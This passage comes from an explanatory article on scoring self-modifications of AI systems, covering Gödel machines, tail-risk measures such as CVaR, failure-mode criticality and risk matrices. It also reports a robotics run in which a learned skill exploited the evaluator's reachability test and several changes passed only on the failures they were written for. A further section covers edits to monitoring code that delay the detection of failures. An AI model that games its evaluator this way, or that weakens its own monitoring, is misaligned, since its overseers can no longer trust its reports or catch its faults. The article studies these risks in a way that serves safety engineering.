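# Risk-adjusted objectives for self-improving systems: weighing expected gain against rare catastrophic failure

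## The choice a self-improving system faces

A self-improving system is a computer system that helps change itself and keeps the changes that pass some test of being better. Each proposed change can be adopted or rejected. The choice is hard because the same change can improve the system's daily work and also make a rare, severe failure more likely. A risk-adjusted objective is a formula that combines the average gain and the rare loss into a single score. The system, or the engineers responsible for it, can use this score to rank the version now running (the incumbent) against a modified version that might replace it (the candidate).

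### What a system can change about itself

Most self-modification today changes the software around an AI model and leaves the model itself unchanged. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is a large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. Engineers turn the model into an agent that can carry out tasks by surrounding it with software called a harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes in the harness the model's standing instructions (its prompts), its tools, its stored memories and the code that determines what runs next and when to stop. All of this is text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness. These edits can greatly improve performance. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of the field, reports that an agent called ELITE went from 60.0 to 85.6 percent on SWE-bench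 Pro, a test of software engineering, with no change to the underlying model.

Some kinds of self-improvement don't require a decision about whether to adopt a change. When a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one, the improvement lasts only for that session. Edits to the harness persist, as Chen and colleagues point out, and they accumulate, so a bad edit can do damage in every later task.

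A system can also change how it learns. It may write its own practice problems, or grade its own answers and train on the best, so that the improvement is stored in its weights. Adopting a trained model is different from adopting the procedure that produced it, because good results from one model do not show that the procedure is reliable. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its acceptance test. A few experiments go further and let a model edit its weights directly. In one that Huxiu describes, a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen before, while smaller models gained nothing or were damaged.

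The most far-reaching change is to build a successor. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says no such system exists yet. According to the newspaper Mint, some companies apply the term more broadly, to any feedback from AI into the making of better models.

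Chen and colleagues also sort these methods by who validates a change. A person may review every change, an automatic test may score changes while people audit the results and control deployment, or the system may generate, validate and apply its own changes without human review. In nearly all the work they survey, people audit the loop, and the standard for what counts as better is fixed and external. All of these arrangements use a rule for accepting changes, so what the rule should reward matters even before full autonomy, although full autonomy removes the person who might notice a poor rule.

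### How far AI takes part in AI development

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only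 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. The average could therefore change if researchers handed over a different mix of tasks, even if the agents' ability stayed the same.

One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but readers must take much of that on trust because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic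 in October 2026* (2026).

### The Gödel machine

The idea of a formal rule for when a system should modify itself is older than any of these systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical computer that rewrites its own program only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with a program in which one part acts on the world, perhaps clumsily at first, and another searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, what the designers know about the environment (including probabilities), the program itself, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things are going. Because the axioms cover the program, the machine can prove theorems about its own future behaviour. The proof searcher generates replacement programs, each paired with a candidate proof that switching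 to it yields higher utility than keeping the current program. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine makes the switch. The replacement may overwrite any part of the old program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward it receives at time t, and T is the end of its life. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ, and both terms are explained below. The machine ranks programs by the expected total reward from now until the end of its life.

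The proof must show that switching to the replacement now has higher utility than leaving the present program as it is. If the program is left as it is, its proof searcher keeps running and might later find a still better replacement. The utility of waiting already includes that prospect, so it is not enough to prove that the replacement beats the present program in its present form. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, by which he means that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

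The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it holds only relative to those axioms and the utility function. If the axioms put the chance of some disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, the machine could produce a valid proof in favour of a ruinous rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must also pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from data, and later designs such as that of Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

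Schmidhuber also remarks that the utility function could prioritise the worst case over the expected case. He does not dwell on this option, since his construction works for any formally specified utility function. But the option matters a great deal for a machine that might do serious harm.

### Expectation and tail

Nobody knows in advance exactly what a candidate will do. At best, one can list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to 1; this list is a probability distribution. The expectation (or expected value) is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If a candidate has a 1 percent chance of losing 200 units and otherwise loses nothing, its expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 units.

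Another candidate, which loses exactly 2 units every time, also has an expected loss of 2. Over many thousands of independent trials the two would lose about the same amount, so an insurer with many thousands of customers could treat them alike. An operator who chooses only once will lose 2 with the steady candidate, but with the other will very probably lose nothing and may lose 200. If a loss of 200 would put the operator out of business, there would be no later trials to bring the average loss back down to 2.

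The two candidates differ in the tail of their loss distributions, where the large, improbable losses are. An expectation averages the tail with all other outcomes, so the tail cannot be recovered from it. A risk measure summarizes the whole distribution of losses in one number, usually with emphasis on the worst outcomes. The measure used here is conditional value at risk, written CVaR_q, which is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes, or "tail loss" for short. With q at 1 percent, the steady candidate has a tail loss of 2 and the other has a tail loss of 200.

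### The risk-adjusted objective

With these notions the objective takes one line:

E[G − L] − λ · CVaR_q(L)

G is the competence gain, the improvement in task performance that a candidate brings over the incumbent before subtracting the cost of failures. L is that cost, in the same units. The first term is therefore the expected net gain, and the second is a penalty for tail loss. The penalty weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much expected net gain is needed to offset each unit of tail loss. At λ = 0.05, a candidate whose tail loss is 100 units higher than a rival's needs 5 more units of expected net gain to score the same. At λ = 0, only expected net gain counts. As λ grows, tail loss comes to decide almost every comparison.

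No theorem determines λ or q, so someone has to choose them, and the choice reflects how much ordinary benefit that person will give up for protection against disaster. The formula also counts a catastrophic loss twice, first in the expected net gain and again in the penalty. Some decision theorists regard this as a double-counting error, while others think the penalty is there precisely to give such losses extra weight.

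### Three candidate edits

Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid, matching supply to demand minute by minute. It can adopt one of three edits to its own control software or keep the current version. Losses are in arbitrary units, but a loss of 20 might represent a short local outage, 200 a blackout across the region, and 5,000 a collapse that wrecks equipment which takes months to replace.

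| Option | Gain | Possible loss | Chance of that loss | Expected loss | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Edit A | 10 | 200 | 1% | 2 | 8 |
| Edit B | 12 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 7 |
| Edit C | 5 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 4 |

The zero loss for keeping the incumbent is a simplification, since real incumbents fail too. Even with that simplification, no option in the table is best on every measure. Edit B brings the largest gain and is the least likely of the three edits to fail, but its failure is by far the worst. Edit C fails most often, one time in twenty, but a failure leaves the grid only 15 units worse off than before, once the gain is counted. Edit A has the highest expected net value, by one unit.

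A Gödel machine with Schmidhuber's typical utility function would choose A if its axioms contained these figures. It would do so even if its search found B first, provided it could expect to find A soon afterwards. Switching to B is worth 7 units more than keeping the incumbent, but waiting for A is worth nearly 8, so no sound proof in favour of switching to B exists. With a worst-case utility function, the same machine would keep the incumbent, because the worst outcomes of A, B and C are net losses of 190, 4,988 and 15, while the worst outcome of keeping the incumbent is zero. The standard of proof is equally strict in both cases, but it does not determine which utility function the machine should have.

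The figures are also less certain than they look in a table. If the true chance of B's failure were 0.07 percent, its expected net value would be 8.5 and it would overtake A. At 0.2 percent, the value would be 2 and B would fall behind C. An error of one in a thousand in this probability is thus enough to move B from first to last among the edits, and the grid's operators may never have seen such a failure.

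The system must choose which edit, if any, to adopt. The operators could reasonably argue that it should maximize expected value, which favors A, and that rejecting every improvement that carries some risk would serve customers badly. They could also reasonably argue that a 1 percent chance of blacking out the region is a large risk to accept for one software edit, particularly when the system will propose another next month.

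## Measuring competence gain and failure criticality

We assumed known gains, losses and probabilities for edits A, B and C, but for real edits these must be estimated before any formula can combine them. Some of the most careful work on predicting gain comes from robotics, where practice time is scarce. Failure grading has a longer history, in weapons, aircraft and chemical plants, and some of its most popular scoring methods can rank a lesser hazard above a worse one.

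### Which improvement is worth making

Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, studied a robot that already has a library of skills, such as grasping a ball or sweeping toys into a bin, and a planner that chains skills together to reach a goal. Between tasks the robot may practise. They define the competence of a skill as the probability that it achieves its intended result, so a robot that picks up the ball in 80 percent of its attempts has a competence of 0.8 at that skill. A plan that uses n skills in a row works at the first try with probability

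c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

where each c is the competence of one skill. The multiplication assumes that a skill's chance of success does not depend on how the previous skill left the objects. Kumar and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since an awkward grasp can spoil the placement that follows.

A robot that always practises its weakest skill can waste its practice time, because that skill may be impossible to improve. In one test environment, the robot must put a ball on a slanted table, and the ball rolls off however carefully the robot places it. Direct placement therefore stays the weakest skill, and the robot could spend all its free time practising it. The solution is to lay a ring on the part of the table that isn't smooth and put the ball inside the ring. A skill can also be weak and quite possible to improve, but of no use for any task that people actually give the robot.

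In the three-step method that Kumar and colleagues propose, the robot first estimates each skill's present competence from its record of successes and failures. Because it may use a skill only a few times between updates, it pools earlier results and starts from an optimistic prior with a mean of about 0.91. It then extrapolates by fitting a curve of competence against the amount of practice and predicting competence after one more attempt. Finally, it situates the skill by putting the predicted competence into the planner and computing how far average success would rise over the tasks it has met so far. It practises the skill that would raise average success the most. The robot doesn't practise direct placement of the ball, because its curve is flat, or unneeded skills, because improving them changes no plan.

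In three simulated environments, this method needed fewer attempts to reach a given success rate than any rival method, including practising the weakest skill or the fastest-improving one. Another experiment changed only the goal. When the robot had to put two toys in a bin, it practised sweeping about 110 times on average and never practised dropping a toy in directly. When it had to put away one toy, it practised dropping about 306 times and never practised sweeping. The gain from a better sweep therefore depended on the task as well as the sweep itself. On a real robot, success rose from 0 to 80 percent in the ball task and from 53 to 93 percent in a playroom task after 240 skill executions. However, these results come from only five runs with three test tasks each, and the rival methods ran only in simulation.

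Kumar's robot looks one practice attempt ahead. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is a mistake. A robot has three skills, each with a competence of 0.1 that rises by 0.1 with every attempt. It can take a short route, which uses only skill 1 and earns a reward of 1, or a long route, which uses skill 2 and then skill 3 and earns 4. One attempt at skill 1 raises the expected reward of the short route from 0.1 to 0.2, while one attempt at skill 2 or 3 raises that of the long route only from 0.04 to 0.08 (0.2 × 0.1 × 4). The robot therefore keeps practising skill 1 and ends with a reward of 1, although a budget of 20 attempts would have let it master skills 2 and 3 and earn 4. With only six attempts, the short route is still the better choice, because practice can raise its expected reward to 0.7, against 0.64 for the long route.

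Vats and colleagues therefore plan the whole budget of attempts at once. Their program predicts how each competence will grow, then searches for the division of attempts that gives the highest expected reward once the robot plans with the improved skills. They prove that the program finds the best division, given the predicted learning curves. In a simulated clean-up task with rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the top, middle and bottom drawers, the program chose the top drawer with a budget of 100 attempts, the middle one with 150 and the bottom one with 250. The one-step methods always chose the easiest drawer. If the predictions are too optimistic, the program can commit the robot to a plan that the robot doesn't have time to master.

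The same thing can happen with software edits. An edit that improves the demand forecast may not help the grid until a second edit lets the controller use the forecast, so an operator who tested each edit alone would reject both.

Neither method does much to account for harm. Kumar's robot extrapolates its competence on the assumption that practice never lowers it, and its practice scheme relies on the robot always being able to return to a position where it can practise. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot with a ring and a ball, but for a system that rewrites its own control software, they would mean ignoring the possibility of regressions and ruin.

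### Failed tasks and previously successful tasks

Regressions are the main concern of Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. In the process they study, an agent edits its harness in response to its own failures. An edit of this kind aims at the tasks that the agent got wrong, and it may break tasks that the agent used to get right. Cai and colleagues score every task between 0 and 1 and split the change in the average score into two parts. In simplified notation:

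ΔJ = F + (1 − Z) · R

ΔJ is the change in the average score over all tasks, and Z is the incumbent's failure rate. F is the contribution to ΔJ from tasks that the incumbent fails, already weighted by their share of all tasks. R is the average change in score on tasks where it succeeds. An agent's output varies from run to run, so the same task can count in both groups. For example, a task that the incumbent fails in three runs out of ten has a weight of 0.3 in the failed group.

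R may be negative. If its average size, regardless of sign, is at most d, then the worst case is that every change on the previously successful tasks was a loss, so

ΔJ ≥ F − (1 − Z) · d

Suppose the incumbent fails 20 percent of its tasks and a candidate raises the score on those tasks by 0.25 on average. F is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which would be the estimated gain if we looked only at the failed tasks. If scores on the other tasks move by at most 0.04 on average, the net gain is at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.018. This bound is cautious, since the net gain could be as high as 0.082 if all the movement on the other tasks were upward. Cai and colleagues base an acceptance rule on this lower bound, with allowances for measurement error.

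Such a limit on the average change can hide a severe loss in a small group of tasks. If the group makes up a share w of the previously successful tasks, the average change within it can be as large as d/w. With d at 0.04, a candidate could satisfy the limit and still fail completely on 4 percent of the tasks that the incumbent completed. For the grid, that 4 percent might be the stormy days. Cai and colleagues offer a stricter limit on the average change over the worst-affected fraction of tasks, which is the CVaR of the previous section applied to changes in score. This stricter limit needs more test data, up to about twenty times as much when the fraction is 5 percent.

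Even the stricter version cannot distinguish a disaster from an ordinary failure, because no task can score below 0. An hour in which the controller burns out a transformer lowers the average exactly as much as an hour in which it returns a useless schedule. Such scores can measure the competence gain G, including ordinary regressions, but severe failures have to be counted separately in L. An analyst must also decide where ordinary regressions end and failure losses begin, and count each event in either G or L, not both.

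### When accepted gains do not add up

Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, reports a long run in which local gains barely helped with the target task. AI agents wrote the control programs and skills of a simulated kitchen robot and installed outside models for it. People could repair the testing software but could not write robot code. A change was accepted only if it fixed the recorded failure it was meant for, and the system also compared old and new versions on fresh scenes. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, in about fifteen steps. The system kept accepting changes, but after 123 rounds of improvement the robot had never completed the task.

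Wang's explanation starts from the product of probabilities that Kumar and colleagues also use. If a change raises the reliability of step j by Δp_j, the probability of completing the task rises by

ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δp_j × (chance of finishing after step j)

Suppose the robot reaches a certain step in one run out of twenty and, once past it, finishes the task one time in five. A repair that raises the step's reliability by 30 percentage points then adds 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to the success rate. The repair is also hard to test because so few runs reach that step. In Wang's experiment, more than half of the fridge runs failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth, so nearly all the accepted changes concerned perception, where the task begins. One improvement to grasping did win repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next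 five rounds produced no task successes.

Some of the gains were not real even locally. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The approach skill learned to park the robot with the object right at the sphere's surface, hundreds of times to within a millimetre, and the grasps that followed could not reach it. About two dozen changes passed only because they fixed the specific failures the agent had seen when it wrote them. People made 113 repairs to the testing software, about two for each of the agent's accepted changes.

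This was one run in one simulator, without control experiments, and the underlying AI models changed during it. Wang therefore claims only to have identified mechanisms, not to have measured their strength. The multiplication holds despite these limits, so G has to be measured on the whole task, under the conditions in which the system will work, rather than by adding up improvements that each passed their own tests.

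### Failure modes and their criticality

To assess failures, engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, is the classic manual. The department cancelled it in 1998, but engineers still use it widely. A failure mode is a particular way an item fails. A valve, for example, may stick open or stick closed. The analyst lists the probable failure modes of each part and traces the effects of each mode up to the whole system. The analyst then assigns the mode to one of four severity categories (catastrophic, critical, marginal or minor), based on the worst outcome that could ultimately result.

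Criticality, in the manual's definition, combines the consequences of a failure mode with its frequency. Its numerical form is

C_m = β · α · λ_p · t

PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality*, a help page for reliability software, defines λ_p as the part's failure rate and t as the length of the mission phase, so λ_p · t is the expected number of failures of that part. α is the share of those failures that occur in a given failure mode, and β is the probability that a failure in that mode leads to the loss the analyst is worried about.

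For example, a circuit breaker might fail at a rate of two per million hours and run for a year, or 8,760 hours. If it sticks closed in 30 percent of its failures, and a stuck breaker leads to a blackout one time in ten, then C_m = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0005, which is one blackout from this cause in roughly 1,900 years. The analyst adds up these numbers for all of an item's failure modes in the same severity category. The total is an expected count of failures, labeled with its severity. The formula does not define how many critical failures are as bad as one catastrophic failure.

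The manual excludes software, which matters for a system that edits its own code. A constant failure rate suits parts that break at random, but a software fault causes a failure whenever the system meets the conditions that trigger it. The analyst therefore has to replace λ_p with the rate at which those conditions arise, which depends on the environment and on what the system is doing. The factor β carries over to software more easily. If the controller has a backup check that catches nine dangerous commands in ten, β is 0.1. An edit that deletes the check to save computing time raises β to 1 and makes the blackout ten times as likely, although it introduces no new fault. The controller is then what MIL-STD-1629A calls a "single failure point", an item whose failure brings down the system because no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for it.

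### Scores that mislead

Reliable estimates of failure rates are hard to get, so many organisations use scores instead. The risk priority number, common in manufacturing, multiplies three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. An explosion might score 10, 1 and 5, and a rattling panel 2, 5 and 5, so both would get 50.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is five times as bad. On many scales, each extra point represents roughly a tenfold increase. If this were true of both severity and occurrence, the explosion would be 100 million times as severe as the rattle and 10,000 times as rare, making its expected loss 10,000 times as large. Adding the scores is the right operation for scales like these. Multiplying them also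 loses most of the information, because the thousand possible combinations give only 120 different products.

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. It is quick to fill in and needs no exact figures, and official standards have encouraged its use. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, shows that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two hazards of very different size can share a cell, and a smaller hazard can fall in a worse cell than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military safety standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

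The errors are worst where likelihood falls as severity rises, and Cox concludes that a matrix can do worse than a random guess there. The three grid edits have this pattern. Suppose the operators score likelihood as 1 below 0.5 percent, 2 from 0.5 to 2 percent and 3 above 2 percent, and score severity as 1 for a loss below 100, 2 from 100 to 1,000 and 3 above 1,000.

| Edit | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected loss |
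|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The matrix ranks A as the riskiest edit and gives B and C the same score, although C's expected loss is a fifth of B's. Different band limits would give a different order, and the operators have no rule for setting them. Converting existing estimates to scores only loses information. When there are no estimates, two experts who both write "unlikely" may mean probabilities a hundred times apart.

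### Target rates and large accidents

Several industries set a maximum failure rate for each level of severity instead of using scores. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours, while level 4 allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion. For a function that operates only in rare emergencies, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one of every 5,000 emergencies, which requires level 3.

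Guidance for the certification of large passenger aircraft is similar. It allows a minor failure condition about once in a thousand flight hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. European rules add that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of operation, so ordinary testing cannot confirm that a system meets the target. Neither industry tries to confirm such a target for software, and both instead require stricter development methods when the consequences of failure would be more severe.

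Comparing an edit with such targets requires knowing how long it will run. If the grid's edits stay in service for a month of 720 hours, B's 0.1 percent chance of collapse is about 1.4 failures per million hours. If an operator applied the aviation limits and classed the collapse as catastrophic, B's rate would be about 1,400 times the limit. C, with 69 failures per million hours, would pass easily if a local outage counted as minor. Gain is not part of this comparison, so an edit with B's chance of collapse and a thousand times its gain would also fail.

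The aviation limits tighten by a factor of 100 from one class to the next. If the harm rises only tenfold with each class, they weigh large accidents more than in proportion to their size. Planners who deal with hazardous sites often set such a weighting openly, on a frequency-fatality curve. The curve shows, for each number N, how often per year accidents with N or more deaths occur, and the regulator draws a limit line of the form

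F(N) = K / N^a

K sets the height of the line and a sets its slope. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed that an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. This gives one point on the line, and analysts usually extend it with a slope of 1. The Netherlands has used a = 2 as a guide for chemical sites. An accident that kills ten people may occur at most once in 100,000 years there, and one that kills a hundred must be a hundred times as rare.

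The exponent a makes a large difference to how the three edits compare. If C's local outage has size 1, A's blackout has size 10 and B's collapse has size 250. With a = 1, probability times size is 0.05 for C, 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B, so B is five times as bad as C. With a = 2, size is squared and the figures become 0.05, 1 and 62.5, so B is 1,250 times as bad as C.

Critics of the steeper line argue that a hundred deaths in separate accidents are as bad as a hundred deaths in one, so a policy that spends more to prevent the single large accident may save fewer lives in total. Its defenders reply that a large accident does harm that the death count misses, because it overwhelms hospitals, empties towns and can destroy the institutions that would have organised the recovery. This is a strong argument for counting those harms, and if they are real, they should be included in the loss itself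 at their estimated size. The penalty weight λ should then reflect only an extra aversion to large losses, beyond the harm they do. An analyst who squares the losses and then also applies λ · CVaR_q(L) penalises the same disaster twice.

### From criticality to a loss

To enter the risk-adjusted objective, a list of failure modes has to become a random quantity L in the units of G. Both must also cover the same period, most simply the time for which the edit will stay in service. One workable form is

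L = Σ_m I_m · (h_m · d_m + r_m + v_m)

The sum runs over the failure modes m. I_m is 1 if the failure occurs during that period and 0 otherwise. h_m is the harm per hour while the failure lasts, and d_m is the number of hours until someone notices it and stops it. r_m is the cost of repair, and v_m is the value of whatever cannot be restored. I_m accounts for likelihood, h_m, r_m and v_m account for severity, and d_m is large when a failure is hard to detect. All of these quantities are uncertain, so each needs a probability distribution. Using the worst-case category of MIL-STD-1629A instead would treat every failure as being as bad as its worst instance.

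Edit A's loss of 200 might come from a 20-hour blackout that causes a loss of 10 units an hour. If the operators could restore the old software and restart the grid in five hours, the loss would fall to 50. A's expected loss would drop from 2 to 0.5, and its expected net value would rise from 8 to 9.5, even though the edit is the same. Edit B's loss of 5,000 might consist of 1,000 for wrecked transformers and 20 a day for the 200 days that the region must manage without them. Restoring the old software within a minute would save almost nothing, because the transformers would already have burned. Reversibility therefore depends on whether the operators can undo the consequences of an edit, not just the edit itself.

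If a failure also prevents later corrections or improvements, v_m has to include their lost value. In the case of ruin, that lost value covers everything the system would have gone on to do, and it can outweigh all the other terms combined.

These terms also depend on which part of the system an edit changes. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a design proposal without experiments, grades the typical risk of a change by the component it alters. Revising an answer is low risk. The risk rises progressively for changes to memory, skills, prompts and model weights, and is highest, at "high to very high", for changes to the mechanism that produces future improvements. These grades are also ordinal, so multiplying by them would repeat the error of the risk priority number, but an analyst can use them to decide how far to look for consequences.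 A false entry in memory does harm only in the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a bad standing instruction affects every task. A flaw in the improvement mechanism can introduce faults into every later edit, and the losses from those faults belong in the L of the edit that introduced the flaw.

Edits to monitoring need the most care because they can raise d_m for otherwise unrelated failures. Suppose the grid loses 1 unit an hour to a drifting sensor. If operators discover the drift after 20 hours, the loss is 20 units. If an edit to the logging code delays discovery to 200 hours, the loss is 200 units, as much as from A's blackout, even though the edit changed nothing that controls the grid. Yang would deny the agent write access to its permissions, the evaluator's policy, the audit records and the shutdown mechanism. Without such a rule, the operators would have to estimate d_m from the records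 of a monitor that the edit had just changed.

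## Measures of tail loss

Working through a candidate's failure modes gives an analyst a distribution of losses, but the operators need a single number to weigh against the gain. There are several ways to get one, and Rockafellar and Royset, in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, relate expected values, utility functions and failure probabilities to one general framework of risk measures. Common measures can still disagree about which candidate is the most dangerous, as the three grid edits show. Each edit has one failure mode, with probability p and loss ℓ, and otherwise loses nothing, so most of the formulas are short.

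### Expected loss and variance

The simplest measure is expected loss. For an edit with a single failure,

E[L] = p · ℓ

which gives 2 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, accept this measure where costs are known to have no long tail. For other cases they ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car, on average, does not crash.

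An old remedy from finance adds a penalty for spread. In Harry Markowitz's original model of investment, as Ogryczak and Sliwinski, in *Efficient Portfolio Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk*, describe it, the investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Applied to losses, the measure is

E[L] + β · Var(L)

where β is a weight and Var(L) = p(1 − p)ℓ² for a single failure. With β = 1, A scores 398, B scores 24,980 and C scores 20.

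These scores are flawed because they can rate an edit as worse than one that always loses at least as much. Edit A can never lose more than 200, yet it scores 398, while an edit certain to lose 200 would score only 200 because a certain loss has no variance. Similarly, a sure loss of 10 scores 10, but a fair coin flip that loses either 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 30. Lowering β only moves the problem to larger losses. A coin flip that loses either 0 or x scores x/2 + βx²/4, which is more than x whenever x exceeds 2/β.

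Majumdar and Pavone give a less extreme case. A robot that uses this measure would choose losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations over losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because the higher first loss narrows the spread. Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, puts the penalty in the same units as the loss but does not fix the problem. An 80 percent chance of losing 10 has a mean loss of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores 12, while a certain loss of 10 scores only 10.

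### Exponential risk

Control engineers often use an exponential measure, also known as entropic risk:

(1/θ) · ln E[e^(θL)]

The entropic risk measure converts each loss L into e^(θL), which grows much faster than L, and averages the results. It then converts the average back into a loss by taking the logarithm and dividing by θ. The result is the certain loss that the decision maker would consider as bad as the gamble. A larger θ means more caution, and as θ approaches zero the measure approaches expected loss.

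In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson applied this idea to systems in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. They looked for the policy with the best certain equivalent, assuming constant sensitivity to risk. Under that assumption, adding the same sum to every outcome does not change the decision maker's preferences, a property of the exponential form.

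With θ = 0.01, the measure is about 6.2 for A, 4,309 for B and 1.1 for C. When θ is small relative to the losses, the measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. This approximation is accurate for C (1.1) but too low for A (4.0) and far too low for B (130). Unlike the variance, the exact formula never gives a score above the largest possible loss.

B's score is high because the exponential of a loss of 5,000 is so large that multiplying it by almost any probability still leaves a huge number. For a loss ℓ this large with probability p, the measure is roughly ℓ − (1/θ) · ln(1/p), which for B is 5,000 − 691, or 4,309. If engineers made the collapse a thousand times less likely, at one chance in a million, B's expected loss would fall from 5 to 0.005, but its exponential risk would fall only to 3,618. The score also depends heavily on θ, falling to 138 at θ = 0.001 and to 6.5 at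 θ = 0.0001. An operator with no firm reason to prefer one value of θ can therefore get almost any score for B.

### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the smallest loss level that the actual loss exceeds with probability at most q:

VaR_q(L) = min { z : P[L > z] ≤ q }

Banks have used value-at-risk (VaR) for decades, and so have engineers in military, nuclear and aerospace work, according to *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008). Keeping VaR below some level is the same as limiting the probability that the loss exceeds that level. This suits events that either happen or don't, such as a robot hitting a wall.

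With q at 1 percent, VaR is 0 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C. C causes a loss 5 percent of the time, which is more than q, so its outage affects VaR. The blackout and the collapse are too rare to affect it. VaR therefore ranks C as the riskiest edit, although C's worst outcome is a short local outage. B's VaR would still be 0 if the collapse caused a loss of 5 million units instead of 5,000.

A's 1 percent chance of failure is exactly on the boundary. At 1.01 percent, its VaR would jump from 0 to 200, and no operator knows the probability of a blackout that precisely.

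Sarykalin and colleagues argue that when the model of extreme losses is poor, a measure that ignores those losses can be more stable and can even perform better on new data. This is a reasonable argument for an investor whose assets usually recover from a crash. It is weaker for a power grid, because uncertainty about the chance of a collapse is little reason to count its loss as zero.

### Conditional value at risk and the worst case

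The exact definition of conditional value at risk, or tail loss, averages VaR over all levels from 0 to q:

CVaR_q(L) = (1/q) ∫₀^q VaR_u(L) du

For an edit with one possible failure, CVaR is ℓ when p is at least q, and pℓ/q when p is smaller. When q is 1 percent, CVaR is 200 for A, 500 for B and 20 for C.

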